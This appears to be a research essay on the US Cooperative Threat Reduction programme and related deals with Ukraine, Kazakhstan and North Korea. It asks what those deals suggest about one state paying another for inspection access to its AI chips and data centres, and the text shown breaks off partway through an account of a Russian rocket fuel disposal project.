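# Cooperative Threat Reduction as payment for access, and whether it could work for AI monitoring

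## What the United States paid for and what access meant

Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) is a US Defense Department programme that, from 1992, paid to dismantle and secure the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons of the former Soviet Union. It is often called the Nunn–Lugar programme, after Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, the senators who proposed it. Russia and the other recipients got money, equipment and expertise. In return, they let American officials and contractors enter some of their military and nuclear sites and check how the aid was used. Government auditors followed the programme for years, leaving an unusually full record of one state paying a rival for access. That record is useful now because a state worried about a rival's artificial intelligence might try a similar bargain, offering some form of payment to inspect the rival's AI chips and data centres.

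### The Soviet collapse and the 1991 Act

A coup failed in Moscow in August 1991, and by the end of December the Soviet Union had dissolved. It left behind about 27,000 nuclear weapons, according to *With Courage and Persistence* (Harahan, 2014), the Defense Department's official history of CTR. Some were strategic weapons, which long-range missiles and bombers could carry to the United States, and the rest were shorter-range tactical weapons. *An Annotated Chronology of Post-Soviet Nuclear Disarmament 1991-1994* (1995) places the strategic weapons in four of the fifteen new states (Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan) and the tactical weapons in most of the fifteen. Ukraine had nominally become the world's third largest nuclear power. Many of the scientists, engineers and soldiers who looked after the weapons could no longer count on being paid.

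Congress acted while the Soviet Union still formally existed. The senators attached their proposal to a bill about transferring tanks and artillery to NATO allies, which became law on 12 December 1991 as the *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act of 1991*. In it Congress noted that the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, had asked for Western help, and named three dangers: that the weapons might be divided among the republics in an unsafe or destabilising way, that someone might steal, sell or use them, and that weapons or know-how might leave Soviet territory. Congress allowed the President to move up to $400 million from the existing defence budget to address them. In July 1992 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Russian Nuclear Weapons* that there was enough money but that officials had not yet assigned most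 of the $400 million to any project.

Before a recipient could get any help, the President had to certify that it was committed to six things: spending substantial resources of its own on dismantling, avoiding military modernisation beyond legitimate defence needs, keeping the components of destroyed warheads out of new ones, helping the United States verify the destruction that the programme paid for, complying with arms control agreements, and respecting human rights. Congress also told the President to encourage repayment in oil and minerals. The commitment to help with verification was only a statement of intent and gave Americans no right to enter any particular site. Agreements with each recipient had to grant that right. The main agreement with Russia was the umbrella agreement of 17 June 1992, the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992), which set the general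 terms for all CTR aid to Russia. SSD stands for "safe, secure, dismantlement".

### Which department did what

By March 2003 the sum had grown to $6.4 billion for programmes of the Defense, Energy and State Departments across the former Soviet Union, according to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Christoff 2003), GAO testimony to a House committee. At first all the money was in the defence budget, and the other departments lent experts. From the 1997 fiscal year, each department budgeted for and managed the projects that relied on its own expertise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. Strictly speaking, CTR is therefore only the Defense Department's share.

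The Defense Department drained the fuel from missiles, transported them and cut them up, and did similar work on bombers, submarines and launchers. It also worked on security for warhead storage sites, a chemical weapons destruction plant and a large store at Mayak, in the Urals, for plutonium from dismantled warheads. The Energy Department concentrated on plutonium and highly enriched uranium that could be used in a bomb. It installed fences, cameras, sensors and entry controls at the buildings that held this material, and by February 2001 these systems helped protect 32 per cent of Russia's stock of about 600 tonnes. The State Department led the negotiation of the broad agreements required before aid could begin. In 1994 it also helped found a centre in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research.

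Christoff called the destruction of missiles, submarines and bombers the most important progress. By 2002 Russia had destroyed 24 ballistic missile submarines, 44 heavy bombers and 395 long-range missiles with American help. For all the former Soviet states, the physicist David Hafemeister cites a Defense Department count from January 2002 of 87 bombers and 652 land- and submarine-based missiles in *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency*. *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reproduces the final tally of what the programme had disposed of by May 2013: 155 bombers, 33 submarines and more than 1,600 land- and submarine-based missiles. The umbrella agreement with Russia lapsed in June 2013.

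These are counts of weapons destroyed with American help. They do not show how many Russia would have destroyed without it, because a treaty already required Russia to eliminate many of them.

### CTR was not an arms control treaty

The obligation came from the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991. START allowed each side 1,600 deployed strategic missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Each type of missile counted as a fixed number of warheads. All four nuclear successor states joined the treaty in May 1992. It entered into force in December 1994 and gave the parties seven years to make the cuts.

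START required the weapons reductions, and CTR paid for some of the work. The umbrella agreement was an aid agreement and did not limit the number of weapons either country could own. American activities depended on funding from Congress, and either government could end the arrangement on ninety days' notice. According to Harahan, work began when a recipient made a specific request. Access was almost entirely one-way. Russia agreed to ease the entry of American staff and contractors, and the United States gained the right to examine the aid, but Russian officials gained no matching right to visit American weapons sites.

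START's own inspections were mutual. Every six months, each side gave the other site diagrams and data on the numbers and locations of its missiles and bombers, then sent inspectors to check the data it had received. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists twelve types of inspection, several with yearly quotas. For example, each side could make fifteen visits a year to confirm updated data or look into suspect sites, and ten to check that a missile carried no more warheads than the formula assigned to it. According to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* (2022), the United States carried out 335 inspections in the treaty's first seven years and Russia carried out 243.

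The two regimes also had different standards. The Congressional Research Service, in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, defines verification as the process by which one country assesses whether another is complying with an agreement. The usual American test is whether the United States can be confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. A CTR audit, in which a US team checked that aid was in the right place and being used as intended, did not have to meet that test. If an auditor found that a crane was missing, that did not by itself indicate a militarily significant violation. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the Defense Threat Reduction Agency came to handle both. Its director, Kenneth Myers, described treaty inspections to the Senate as the agency's arms control mission.

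Still, the treaty helped the aid programme a great deal. Christoff attributed the success with missiles and bombers to goals both countries had already agreed in START and to relatively open access for the Americans. Where no treaty set the goal, as with warhead stores and biological laboratories, Russia often kept American staff out. This is a caution for anyone hoping to copy the programme, because its best results came from paying to help Russia keep a promise it had already made, under American inspections it had already accepted.

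### Three purposes of access

Access means permission for the payer's people to enter a site or inspect an object, under agreed limits. Contractors need some access to do their work. For example, they have to see a building before they can design an alarm system for it. A payer may also want access to account for its aid, to confirm that the recipient has destroyed a weapon as promised, or to learn about the rest of the arsenal. A right to access for one of these purposes does not include access for the others.

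The umbrella agreement most directly served the purpose of accounting for the aid. Its Article XIII gave American representatives "the right to examine the use of any material, training or other services", on site "if possible", and to inspect the related records during the agreement and for three years afterwards. According to the Arms Control Association's *Consolidating Threat Reduction*, US federal procurement rules also stopped CTR from paying for better warhead storage unless Russia gave US specialists access. But Article XIII is about the aid, and examining the aid can give a very narrow view. In 2000 about 6,800 senior weapons scientists were doing civilian research, such as vaccine development, with support from the three departments. Most of this work was part-time. The departments could follow the projects they paid for, but Christoff told Congress that they knew little about what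 the scientists did the rest of the week.

Inspectors confirmed destruction mainly under START. When a party scrapped a heavy bomber or a mobile missile, the other side's inspectors could check that it had followed the agreed procedure. The Arms Control Association (1998) quoted a count for the four successor states of more than 300 land-based missiles, 170 submarine-launched missiles and 47 heavy bombers "verifiably eliminated". Inspectors could be sure that an eliminated bomber would not fly again, but they could not say what had happened to the nuclear weapons it once carried because, as Hafemeister points out, START did not cover warheads after their removal from a missile or aircraft.

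The United States needed a separate agreement to learn about the rest of the arsenal, and it sought one. In September 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange detailed figures on their total stocks of warheads and weapons-usable material. Their *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* of nuclear reductions, issued in May 1995, went further, calling for regular data exchanges and for each side to monitor the other's stores of material from dismantled warheads. The aim was transparency, meaning information that a state lets another have about its activities, whether or not it is enough to prove compliance. Russia broke off the talks in late 1995, and the two sides never resumed them. The Jamestown Foundation reported that neither the data exchange nor the monitoring took place, and that the governments had made no progress on a legal agreement to protect the data.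 The umbrella agreement, which was in force throughout these months, gave American officials the right to examine the equipment they had supplied, but they had no agreed way to find out how many warheads Russia owned.

Hafemeister reports three explanations for the collapse of the talks from Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security. Tsarist and communist habits of secrecy made the Russian government very reluctant to open its nuclear affairs. Many American officials were just as unwilling to let Russians into American facilities. And Washington never offered a strategic or financial incentive large enough to overcome the reluctance. If Bunn is right about the incentives, the collapse is weak evidence on whether a larger incentive would have secured the figures. It is better evidence that aid for dismantling would not secure them without a further incentive.

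The separation was not perfect. People who spend weeks at a missile base notice things, and Hafemeister credits the security programmes with giving the United States unprecedented access to Russian facilities. But what visitors learn incidentally depends on where the host lets them go, and the payer cannot demand it or plan on it.

### Compute, AI chips and data centres

In AI, a payer would most likely ask to see compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI models. To train a model, computers work through a very large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. For a leading model, this can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes little computing for each question but a great deal when millions of people are asking. Both jobs rely mostly on specialised AI chips,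 which perform huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Operators install these chips in data centres, buildings with fast networks to link them, a large electricity supply and cooling equipment.

The amount of computing in a training run follows from simple arithmetic:

total operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds of running time

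Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and that a training run uses them at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days. The total is about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. Ten times as many chips would perform the same number in ten days. A monitor who knows the number and speed of a site's chips can therefore calculate the largest training run the site could complete in a given time. Electricity use offers a rough cross-check. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, draws one kilowatt, the site needs about 10 megawatts, which is hard to hide from someone who can see the power lines and cooling plant.

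Hafemeister explains that START's negotiators built the treaty around missiles, silos, submarines and bombers partly because these are much larger than warheads, easier to count and harder to hide. A big data centre is similarly conspicuous, but a single chip is small enough to carry, and a trained model is only a file, which its owner can secretly copy to another country.

The purposes of access also carry over to AI monitoring. A state that had supplied chips or power equipment might want to check that they were still at the agreed site. If the host had promised not to conduct training runs above a certain size, the monitor would need evidence of what the chips had been doing, perhaps from job records or measurements of power and network traffic, because a count of idle and busy chips would not show this. The monitor might also want to know how much compute the host had elsewhere, which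 models it had trained there and what those models could do. The host would have strong reasons to refuse much of this, because anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model, and the same machines may hold customers' private data or military work.

Chips are also harder to check than missiles were. Once workers have cut a missile into pieces, it stays that way, and an inspector can photograph the pieces. But a chip can be switched from a permitted task in the morning to a forbidden one in the afternoon and look the same from the outside.

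## Judging whether a recipient will sell access

Matthew Bunn thought the 1995 warhead talks failed partly because Washington offered too little. But for some pairs of states, no price would leave both better off, and a payer should try to find out whether this is true in its case before it drafts an agreement.

### A simple model of the bargain

Let p be the payment and b the recipient's own gain from the project, such as getting rid of missiles it cannot afford to guard. Let c be the cost to the recipient of being seen, which includes lost secrets, exposed weaknesses and trouble with its own generals. On the payer's side, v is the value of the access, and h is any harm the payment does to the payer, for instance by freeing the recipient's money for new weapons. The recipient accepts if p + b is greater than c. The payer agrees if v is greater than p + h. Both conditions hold only when

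c − b < p < v − h

Suppose, for illustration, that the recipient values staying unobserved at 100 and the project at 60, the payer values access at 80, and the payment does no harm. Any payment between 40 and 80 then benefits both sides.

Now suppose the recipient grows richer and can fund the project itself. It loses little by turning down the help, so b falls to 10. The recipient needs more than 90 but the payer will give at most 80, so no deal is possible, even though neither government has become more hostile. Russia's recovery later strained CTR in a similar way.

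Harm caused by the payment lowers the top of the range. If every unit paid does half a unit of harm, a payment of p costs the payer 1.5p, and the most it would pay drops from 80 to about 53. With b back at 60, the range is 40 to 53. At one unit of harm for every unit paid, the range closes. Some members of Congress raised this objection to CTR itself, believing that the programme had made the United States less safe by subsidising the Russian defence establishment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*.

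When the harm does not depend on the size of the payment, the condition for a deal reduces to b + v > c + h. The payment drops out because it only divides the gain between the two states. If the recipient refuses, the payer may therefore do better by seeking a less intrusive form of access, which lowers c, than by raising its offer.

The model leaves out a lot. Neither side knows the other's numbers, and a recipient that wants more money has reason to exaggerate c. If refusing would bring isolation or sanctions, avoiding them also counts towards b. A recipient may also doubt that it will be paid. If it sees an even chance of non-payment, a promised 60 is worth only 30 to it, less than the 40 it needs.

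### Ukraine

Ukraine's 1994 deal tests the model only in part, because Ukraine was mainly selling the weapons themselves, so c has to include what it lost by giving them up. Steven Pifer, a former American ambassador to Ukraine, gives the fullest account in *The Trilateral Process* (2011). He counts 176 long-range missiles, 44 bombers and about 1,900 strategic warheads on Ukrainian soil when the Soviet Union fell. Ukraine wanted four things settled before it gave up the weapons: its security afterwards, compensation for the uranium in the warheads, the cost of destroying the missiles and silos, and the conditions under which all this would happen.

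Keeping the weapons was a poor alternative for Ukraine. Soon after independence, senior officers of the rocket army in Ukraine spent a day with foreign and defence ministry officials working out what an independent nuclear force would require. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests. It would have had to replace the tritium in the warheads, a gas that boosts the explosion and decays over time. Many of the warheads and missiles would reach the end of their service life by the late 1990s. The force would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions. The government never made this review public, and Pifer suspects it feared that doing so would weaken its bargaining position. Ukraine's true c was therefore lower than it appeared to American negotiators.

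Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Leonid Kravchuk of Ukraine signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine agreed to send all its strategic warheads to Russia. In exchange it got several kinds of payment:

- Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations, with uranium equivalent to that in the warheads, less the cost of converting it.
- The United States would provide at least $175 million of CTR money for destroying missiles, bombers and silos.
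- The United States, Russia and Britain would give security assurances once Ukraine had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons and START was in force.
- In a private letter, Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical warheads that Ukraine had already handed over in 1992. The two governments soon settled on writing off $400–520 million of Ukrainian energy debt.

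In the first instalment of the exchange, which was to take ten months, Ukraine would hand over at least 200 warheads and Russia would deliver fuel containing 100 tons of uranium. Minatom, the Russian ministry that ran the nuclear weapons complex, could not afford to start. The United States was already buying uranium from Russia, so it advanced the ministry $60 million against those purchases. The last warheads left Ukraine by 1 June 1996, the date Kravchuk had privately promised.

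CTR money addressed one of Ukraine's four demands, the cost of destruction. The $175 million was less than half the lower figure for the debt relief, and far less than the cost of keeping a nuclear force. Pifer lists money among five reasons for the success and credits it with moving the process along at key points. Until June 1993, for example, American officials had refused to release aid before Ukraine's parliament ratified START and approved joining the NPT. They then offered to start releasing it once Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles, and by July Ukraine was removing them from twenty older missiles.

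Other inducements probably weighed more. Ukraine wanted ties with the West and feared isolation, especially after a Russian nationalist party did well in the elections of December 1993. Pifer thinks Secretary of State Warren Christopher helped bring about the final progress when he visited Kyiv that October and described a relationship that went beyond nuclear weapons. He also suspects that the earlier American fixation on the weapons made some Ukrainians value them more as a bargaining chip. In the model's terms, American officials had revealed v, and the asking price rose towards it. Nunn and Lugar's foreword to Harahan's history seems about right in claiming only that their programme "facilitated the arrangements" by which Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons.

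The bargain also included some access, which Russia granted to Ukraine. In March 1992 Kravchuk had stopped sending tactical warheads to Russia, saying he had no guarantee that the Russians were dismantling them. Shipments resumed after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians watch the dismantling, and the 1994 agreements extended this to strategic warheads. The Russian military regarded the step as almost unprecedented. Russian experts did not want to discuss the details in front of Americans, which encouraged them to settle the matter with Ukraine alone. How much a state objects to being watched evidently depends on who is watching. Ukrainian officers had served in the same rocket forces as the Russians and presumably knew many of the secrets already.

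Because Ukraine received everything in one package, no one can say what it would have done without the money. Ukraine also wanted American involvement as a counterweight to Russia, so we can learn little from its case about a rival that sees the payer as its main threat.

The security assurances also failed to protect Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States reaffirmed their commitment to respect Ukraine's borders and refrain from using force against it. American officials had deliberately kept the document from being legally binding and insisted on the word "assurance" instead of the stronger "guarantee". Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Any government offered such promises now will discount them heavily. The fuel and debt relief, by contrast, did not depend on Russia's later conduct once they had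 been delivered.

### Kazakhstan and Project Sapphire

Kazakhstan had 104 heavy missiles and about 40 bombers, and according to Pifer it reached agreement with Russia relatively quickly. President Nursultan Nazarbayev had leaned towards giving up the weapons from the start. He wavered in early 1992 while watching what Ukraine would do, but returned to his original preference by May. Kazakhstan joined the NPT in February 1994.

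Kazakhstan also had about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium in a warehouse at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant, near Ust-Kamenogorsk. The Soviet Union had meant it as submarine fuel, but it was enough for about 24 bombs. Records and security at the warehouse were poor. In October 1994 an American team of 31 arrived in secret for an operation called Project Sapphire. The team worked twelve hours a day for four weeks to repack the contents of more than a thousand containers, then flew the uranium to the United States. Vladimir Shkolnik, who headed Kazakhstan's nuclear energy agency, put the compensation at about $30 million (roughly $50,000 a kilogram), including medical equipment, computers and vehicles.

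This was close to an ideal case for the model. Kazakhstan had no use for the uranium and no means of maintaining a nuclear force. The secrets in the warehouse were Soviet, and Russian officials had dismissed the material as waste, so c was very low. Kazakhstan also gained a lot by getting rid of a dangerous burden and improving its standing with the United States, whose companies could develop its oil. For the United States, keeping two dozen bombs' worth of uranium off the black market was worth far more than $30 million. The range of payments acceptable to both sides was so wide that almost any reasonable offer would have worked, so the success is weak evidence that payment is effective. The Americans also needed to enter only once, because there was nothing left to monitor after the aircraft left, whereas a payer that wants to know how a rival uses its data centres has to keep going back.

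### North Korea's Agreed Framework

North Korea remained hostile to the United States throughout its bargain. It had joined the NPT in 1985, and in 1992 it reportedly declared about 90 grams of plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. North Korea said the plutonium came from a single round of reprocessing, the chemical extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. Inspectors concluded there had been several. North Korea then restricted the inspections and announced that it would leave the treaty.

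Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994, which was not part of CTR, North Korea froze five nuclear facilities and promised to dismantle them later. The United States agreed to arrange two light-water reactors, a type that American officials considered harder to use for weapons, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), bought the oil and was to build the reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2005) also lists diplomatic representation, relief from the American embargo and a nuclear security guarantee among the benefits.

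GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998) reports that the IAEA kept inspectors in the country continuously. They sealed equipment at the working reactor, the fuel plant and the reprocessing plant, installed video cameras, and could inspect some unsealed areas with 20 to 60 minutes' notice. At two unfinished reactors, they took photographs a few times a year and compared them with earlier ones. The IAEA was confident that work had stopped at all five facilities.

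The IAEA could see little else. North Korea refused to let inspectors put instruments on the tanks of liquid waste at the reprocessing plant, wipe surfaces to test for radioactive traces, or measure the plutonium in the spent fuel. It allowed visits to some technical buildings only case by case. It also claimed to have made only half the graphite blocks for a reactor due to be finished in 1995, and gave the IAEA too little information to rule out that it had hidden more.

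Most of these refusals kept inspectors from learning how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1994. The waste and the fuel held evidence of this, but the Agreed Framework postponed the question until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete. North Korea argued that it was therefore cooperating fully. American officials replied that full cooperation meant preserving the evidence, though they admitted to GAO that the text did not say so. The IAEA warned that the chance to check the 1992 declaration "might be lost" as the evidence decayed.

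Under the model, North Korea may have divided access in this way because showing inspectors an idle plant lost it little beyond the plant's output, and the oil compensated for that. Letting them sample the waste might have exposed a false declaration, and the oil was not enough to make North Korea take that risk. American negotiators held back a larger payment for that access, the key reactor components. In July 1998 the State Department conceded that North Korea had still not given the IAEA the access it needed, but repeated that the components would not arrive until it did (*State Dept Daily Briefing*, 1998). Officials told GAO that if North Korea broke off the deal before then, it would have some oil and the "empty shells" of two reactors.

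Critics were only partly right that the United States was paying for something North Korea already owed. North Korea already had a duty to account for its past plutonium, and the Agreed Framework allowed it to defer that accounting. But the UN Security Council, in a statement reproduced by the IAEA, called the freeze "a voluntary measure beyond what is required by the Treaty".

Critics also complained that the aid did harm. A speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing said, "As U.S. assistance is growing, so is the range of their missiles," and added that North Korea had diverted at least $11 million of fuel aid. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) reports that State Department officials acknowledged that perhaps 5 per cent of the oil had gone to unauthorised uses. Spending on oil had reached $222 million by July 1999, so 5 per cent is about $11 million, a small share of the total.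 The larger worry was that even properly used oil and food would save a hostile government money, and nobody could measure how much of the saving went into missiles.

### The price of a look at Kumchang-ni

In August 1998, American intelligence agencies raised questions about a huge excavation at Kumchang-ni, which was not among the five frozen facilities. North Korea reportedly asked for $300 million to let Americans in. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection*, American officials said they would not pay for access. In March 1999, they agreed to a project to improve potato yields and described further food aid as purely humanitarian.

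Few people believed that the food was separate from access to the site. The Arms Control Association reported that officials speaking on background clearly connected the two. Famine had killed up to 2 million North Koreans in three years, according to congressional estimates in CBS News' *N. Korea*, so food was an obvious thing to offer. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* says North Korea later received 600,000 tons of food, worth about the $300 million it had first demanded. The Heritage Foundation's *Time for a New North Korea Policy* put the price of entry at $200 million in grain and called it too high.

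American inspectors entered the site in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. Observers quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea to Open Suspected Arms Site to the U.S* (1999) had expected this, since North Korea was very unlikely to sell a visit to a site with something to find. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an inspection harms the host by 30 if the tunnels are empty and by 500 if they hold a reactor. A host offered a payment worth 60 accepts only if the tunnels are empty. Its acceptance is therefore informative even before the inspectors arrive, unless it has used the months of negotiation to clear the site. But the visit settles the matter only for that site, and North Korea had thousands of other caves, as a Republican congressional aide told the newspaper.

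According to Nuclear Engineering International, North Korea at one stage proposed different terms, under which it would allow a visit if the United States agreed to compensate it should the inspectors find no wrongdoing. This arrangement has some merit because a guilty host earns nothing, but it also gives an innocent host a reason to look suspicious. Benjamin Gilman, who chaired the House committee on foreign affairs, feared that North Korea and others would start charging the United States for "ensuring their compliance with international agreements".

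### Why the Agreed Framework failed

The bargain collapsed within three months in 2002, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Washington announced that North Korean officials had admitted on 4 October to having a uranium enrichment programme. North Korea at first denied making the admission. KEDO suspended the oil in November. On 12 December North Korea said it would restart the frozen facilities, and on 31 December the inspectors left. North Korea then withdrew from the NPT.

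One explanation is that North Korea cheated. Enriched uranium is another route to a bomb, and producing it requires none of the five frozen facilities. On this view, the government sold access to the plutonium plants because it could pursue a weapon elsewhere, where there were no seals or cameras.

Scoop's *The 1994 Agreed Framework* (2021), an opinion article, argues that North Korea followed its obligations to the letter while the United States deliberately did not. The payment record supports part of this complaint. GAO found that KEDO finished delivering the 1997 oil in January 1998 and the 1998 oil in February 1999. Almost five years after the signing, there was still no agreed schedule for delivering the reactors. But GAO attributed the late oil to a shortage of funds, which does not show bad faith, and North Korea's enrichment programme is hard to reconcile with the claim that it complied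 to the letter.

The design of the bargain may also have contributed. The United States held back the reactor components that North Korea most wanted, North Korea held back the plutonium history that the United States most wanted, and the agreement tied both to a construction milestone with no date, so every delay in building the reactors also postponed the inspections. American officials familiar with the talks told GAO that North Korea valued this postponement as leverage to make the United States deliver.

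The late deliveries may have pushed North Korea towards enrichment, or it may have intended to keep a second route open whatever was delivered, or both. The inspectors' record can't be used to settle this, because it covers the five facilities and not the government's intentions. It does show that payment kept a hostile state's known plutonium plants idle and under watch for eight years.

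## Setting the payment and writing the right of entry

North Korea was paid in oil, food and the promise of reactors. Under CTR, the Defense Department paid the former Soviet states first in equipment and later in work, and avoided giving their governments cash. The form of payment affects how much the payer can lose if the recipient changes its mind, and the written agreements affect what the payer can do about it. The Pentagon learned this from two projects to dispose of Russian rocket fuel, which cost almost $200 million without disposing of any fuel.

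### Equipment, services and finished work

In its first years CTR mostly shipped goods such as cranes, trucks, cutting tools and railcars. Equipment made up 45 per cent of the aid in 1994 and less than 1 per cent in 2000, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001). By then the Defense Department had committed about $2.5 billion, including $340 million for equipment.

The change began because the recipients said they could no longer afford to finish the destruction work and were falling behind schedule. Equipment is little use to a base that cannot pay people to operate it. From the mid-1990s the Department hired American companies to organise the work. At sensitive sites, where Americans could not go freely, it often hired local firms directly.

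Services also leave the recipient much less to divert than equipment does. Equipment keeps its value after delivery, so the recipient can move it, sell it or put it to another use, and the payer has to keep checking where it is. CTR's service contracts with the recipient countries had a firm fixed price, and the Department paid only after the contractor had reached an agreed milestone and a US government representative had accepted the work. These terms protect the payer against work that is bad or never done, and make the contractor absorb any cost overrun. They also give the recipient a practical reason to grant access, because the representative usually has to see the work before accepting it.

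Acceptance, though, establishes only that the contractor did what the contract describes. If the contract is for a factory, the representative can properly accept a well-built factory that will never have anything to process.

What the payer stands to lose at any moment is roughly

exposure = money spent − value of results received − resale value of what is left

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a payer has 100 to spend on scrapping ten submarines. If it pays a shipyard 10 after each one, its exposure never rises above zero. If it first builds a scrapping plant for 100, its exposure climbs towards 100 and starts to fall only when the first submarine arrives. CTR used something close to the first method. Russian companies dismantled the submarines, and the Pentagon paid as they progressed.

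Payment by results moves the risk to the recipient, who must fund each stage and trust the payer to reimburse it. A poor recipient may be unable to fund the work in advance, as Minatom was when it needed an American advance to begin its exchange with Ukraine. Smaller stages help because the recipient has less to finance before the next payment.

### The umbrella agreement

The umbrella agreement with Russia, the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program*, settled questions that would otherwise have come up in every project. Its main terms were these:

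| Subject | What Russia accepted |
|---|---|
| Use of the aid | Russia would not pass the aid to anyone outside the two governments and their agents, or use it for another purpose, without written American consent. |
| Liability | Russia would bring no claims against the United States, its staff or its contractors for damage to Russian state property or for the death or injury of Russian personnel. It would also take responsibility for claims by third parties. Contract disputes were an exception. |
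| Immunity | American government employees would have the same privileges and immunities as an embassy's administrative and technical staff. |
| Tax and customs | The Americans and their contractors would pay no Russian tax on the work, and could bring equipment in and out without duties, licences or customs inspections. |
| Protection | Russia would take all reasonable measures to keep the aid secure and prevent its seizure. |
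| Examination | American officials could examine the use of the aid and the related records, under procedures that the two sides still had to agree. |

The programme could hardly have worked without its liability and tax terms. A company that drains toxic fuel from a missile risks ruinous claims if something explodes, and few would take the job without protection. When a recipient government taxes aid, it in effect receives cash with no conditions attached. The Congressional Research Service describes an Energy Department programme for weapons scientists in which Russian institutes received only about a third of the money, and taxes, fees and other charges then reduced what reached the scientists.

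Officials also have to apply a written exemption. Russia's 2004 government reorganisation affected the committee that granted tax exemptions and resolved customs problems for CTR. Work on a chemical weapons destruction plant stalled until its equipment cleared customs, according to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005).

The examination clause was weaker than it looks because Russia also had to accept the procedures, so a disagreement over them could suspend the right without anyone formally denying it. The clause also lasted at most three years after the agreement ended, while Russia's promises on use, liability, immunity, tax and protection continued indefinitely. Once the clause expired, Russia would still owe the United States proper use of the equipment, but the Americans would have no right under the agreement to check.

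Negotiating such terms took time. Belarus did not sign its umbrella agreement until October 1992, and Ukraine and Kazakhstan signed theirs in late 1993. After three years the Pentagon had spent about a tenth of the $1.2 billion Congress had provided, and its authority to spend $329 million had lapsed. The Congressional Research Service blames several things for the delay, including the first Bush administration's lack of enthusiasm and slow contracting, but the umbrella agreements had to be signed first.

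### The implementing agreements

The umbrella agreement left the content of each project to implementing agreements, but took precedence over them in any conflict. On 30 July 1992, the US Defense Department and a Russian presidential committee signed an early implementing agreement on destroying chemical weapons. Ledogar (1992) sent its full text to the Conference on Disarmament in *Letter dated 3 August 1992 from the Representative of the United States*.

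The Pentagon would spend no more than $25 million, including transport. It would draw up a plan for destroying the weapons, supply detectors and alarms, and train Russian specialists. It could also choose to provide mobile destruction equipment, laboratories and medical facilities. Russian specialists would visit American destruction plants as part of the aid, not as inspectors.

The Russian committee had to use the aid only for destroying chemical weapons, and to check within ten days that each delivery met the specifications. American officials could examine the aid a few times a year. They could also visit any place where the Pentagon's contractors were working, to monitor progress, and the annual limit did not apply to these visits. The Pentagon disclaimed any responsibility for ensuring that Russia used the aid properly, which protected it legally if something went wrong but gave it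 no way to fix the problem.

The text did not oblige Russia to destroy a set quantity of weapons by a set date. This was perhaps reasonable for a planning and training project. The same one-sidedness did much more harm in the missile agreement, which the Pentagon signed with Russia's Committee for Defense Industries in August 1993 and used for both rocket fuel projects.

Other departments relied on the same framework. An agreement on protecting nuclear material, reprinted in the National Research Council's *Strengthening Long-Term Nuclear Security* (2006), places all its activities under the 1992 umbrella agreement, as amended by the two governments in June 1999. That amendment played an unintended part in the rocket fuel affair.

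### The rocket fuel that went into space

Many Russian strategic missiles burned a liquid fuel the Russians call heptyl with an oxidiser called amyl. Workers have to drain a missile before they can safely cut it up, and Russian officials said their storage tanks were full. Russia asked for help disposing of 30,000 tonnes of heptyl and 123,000 tonnes of oxidiser. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) gives the fullest account of what followed.

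The Pentagon first planned to supply mobile incinerators, but in 1994 it decided to pay for plants that would convert the fuel into commercial products. It also sent 670 tank containers, 125 flatbed railcars and seven cranes to move and store the fuel. In April 1995 an American company, Thiokol, won the contract for the heptyl plant, at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Pentagon later took over the cost of equipment and infrastructure that Russia had agreed to finance.

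Over the same period, Russia gained a better use for the fuel. In September 1993 the United States signed a separate agreement letting Russia sell space launches to international customers. Russia's Proton rocket burns more than 170 tonnes of heptyl per launch. By the mid-1990s Russia had stopped making new heptyl, and in 1996 officials decided to reprocess the fuel from old missiles for commercial launches.

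Nobody told the Pentagon until January 2002, when its officials heard in informal conversation with the Russian Aviation and Space Agency, which was by then responsible for the Russian side of the project. An agency official confirmed it by telephone on 13 February. The heptyl plant was almost complete, and the contractor expected to start running it that July.

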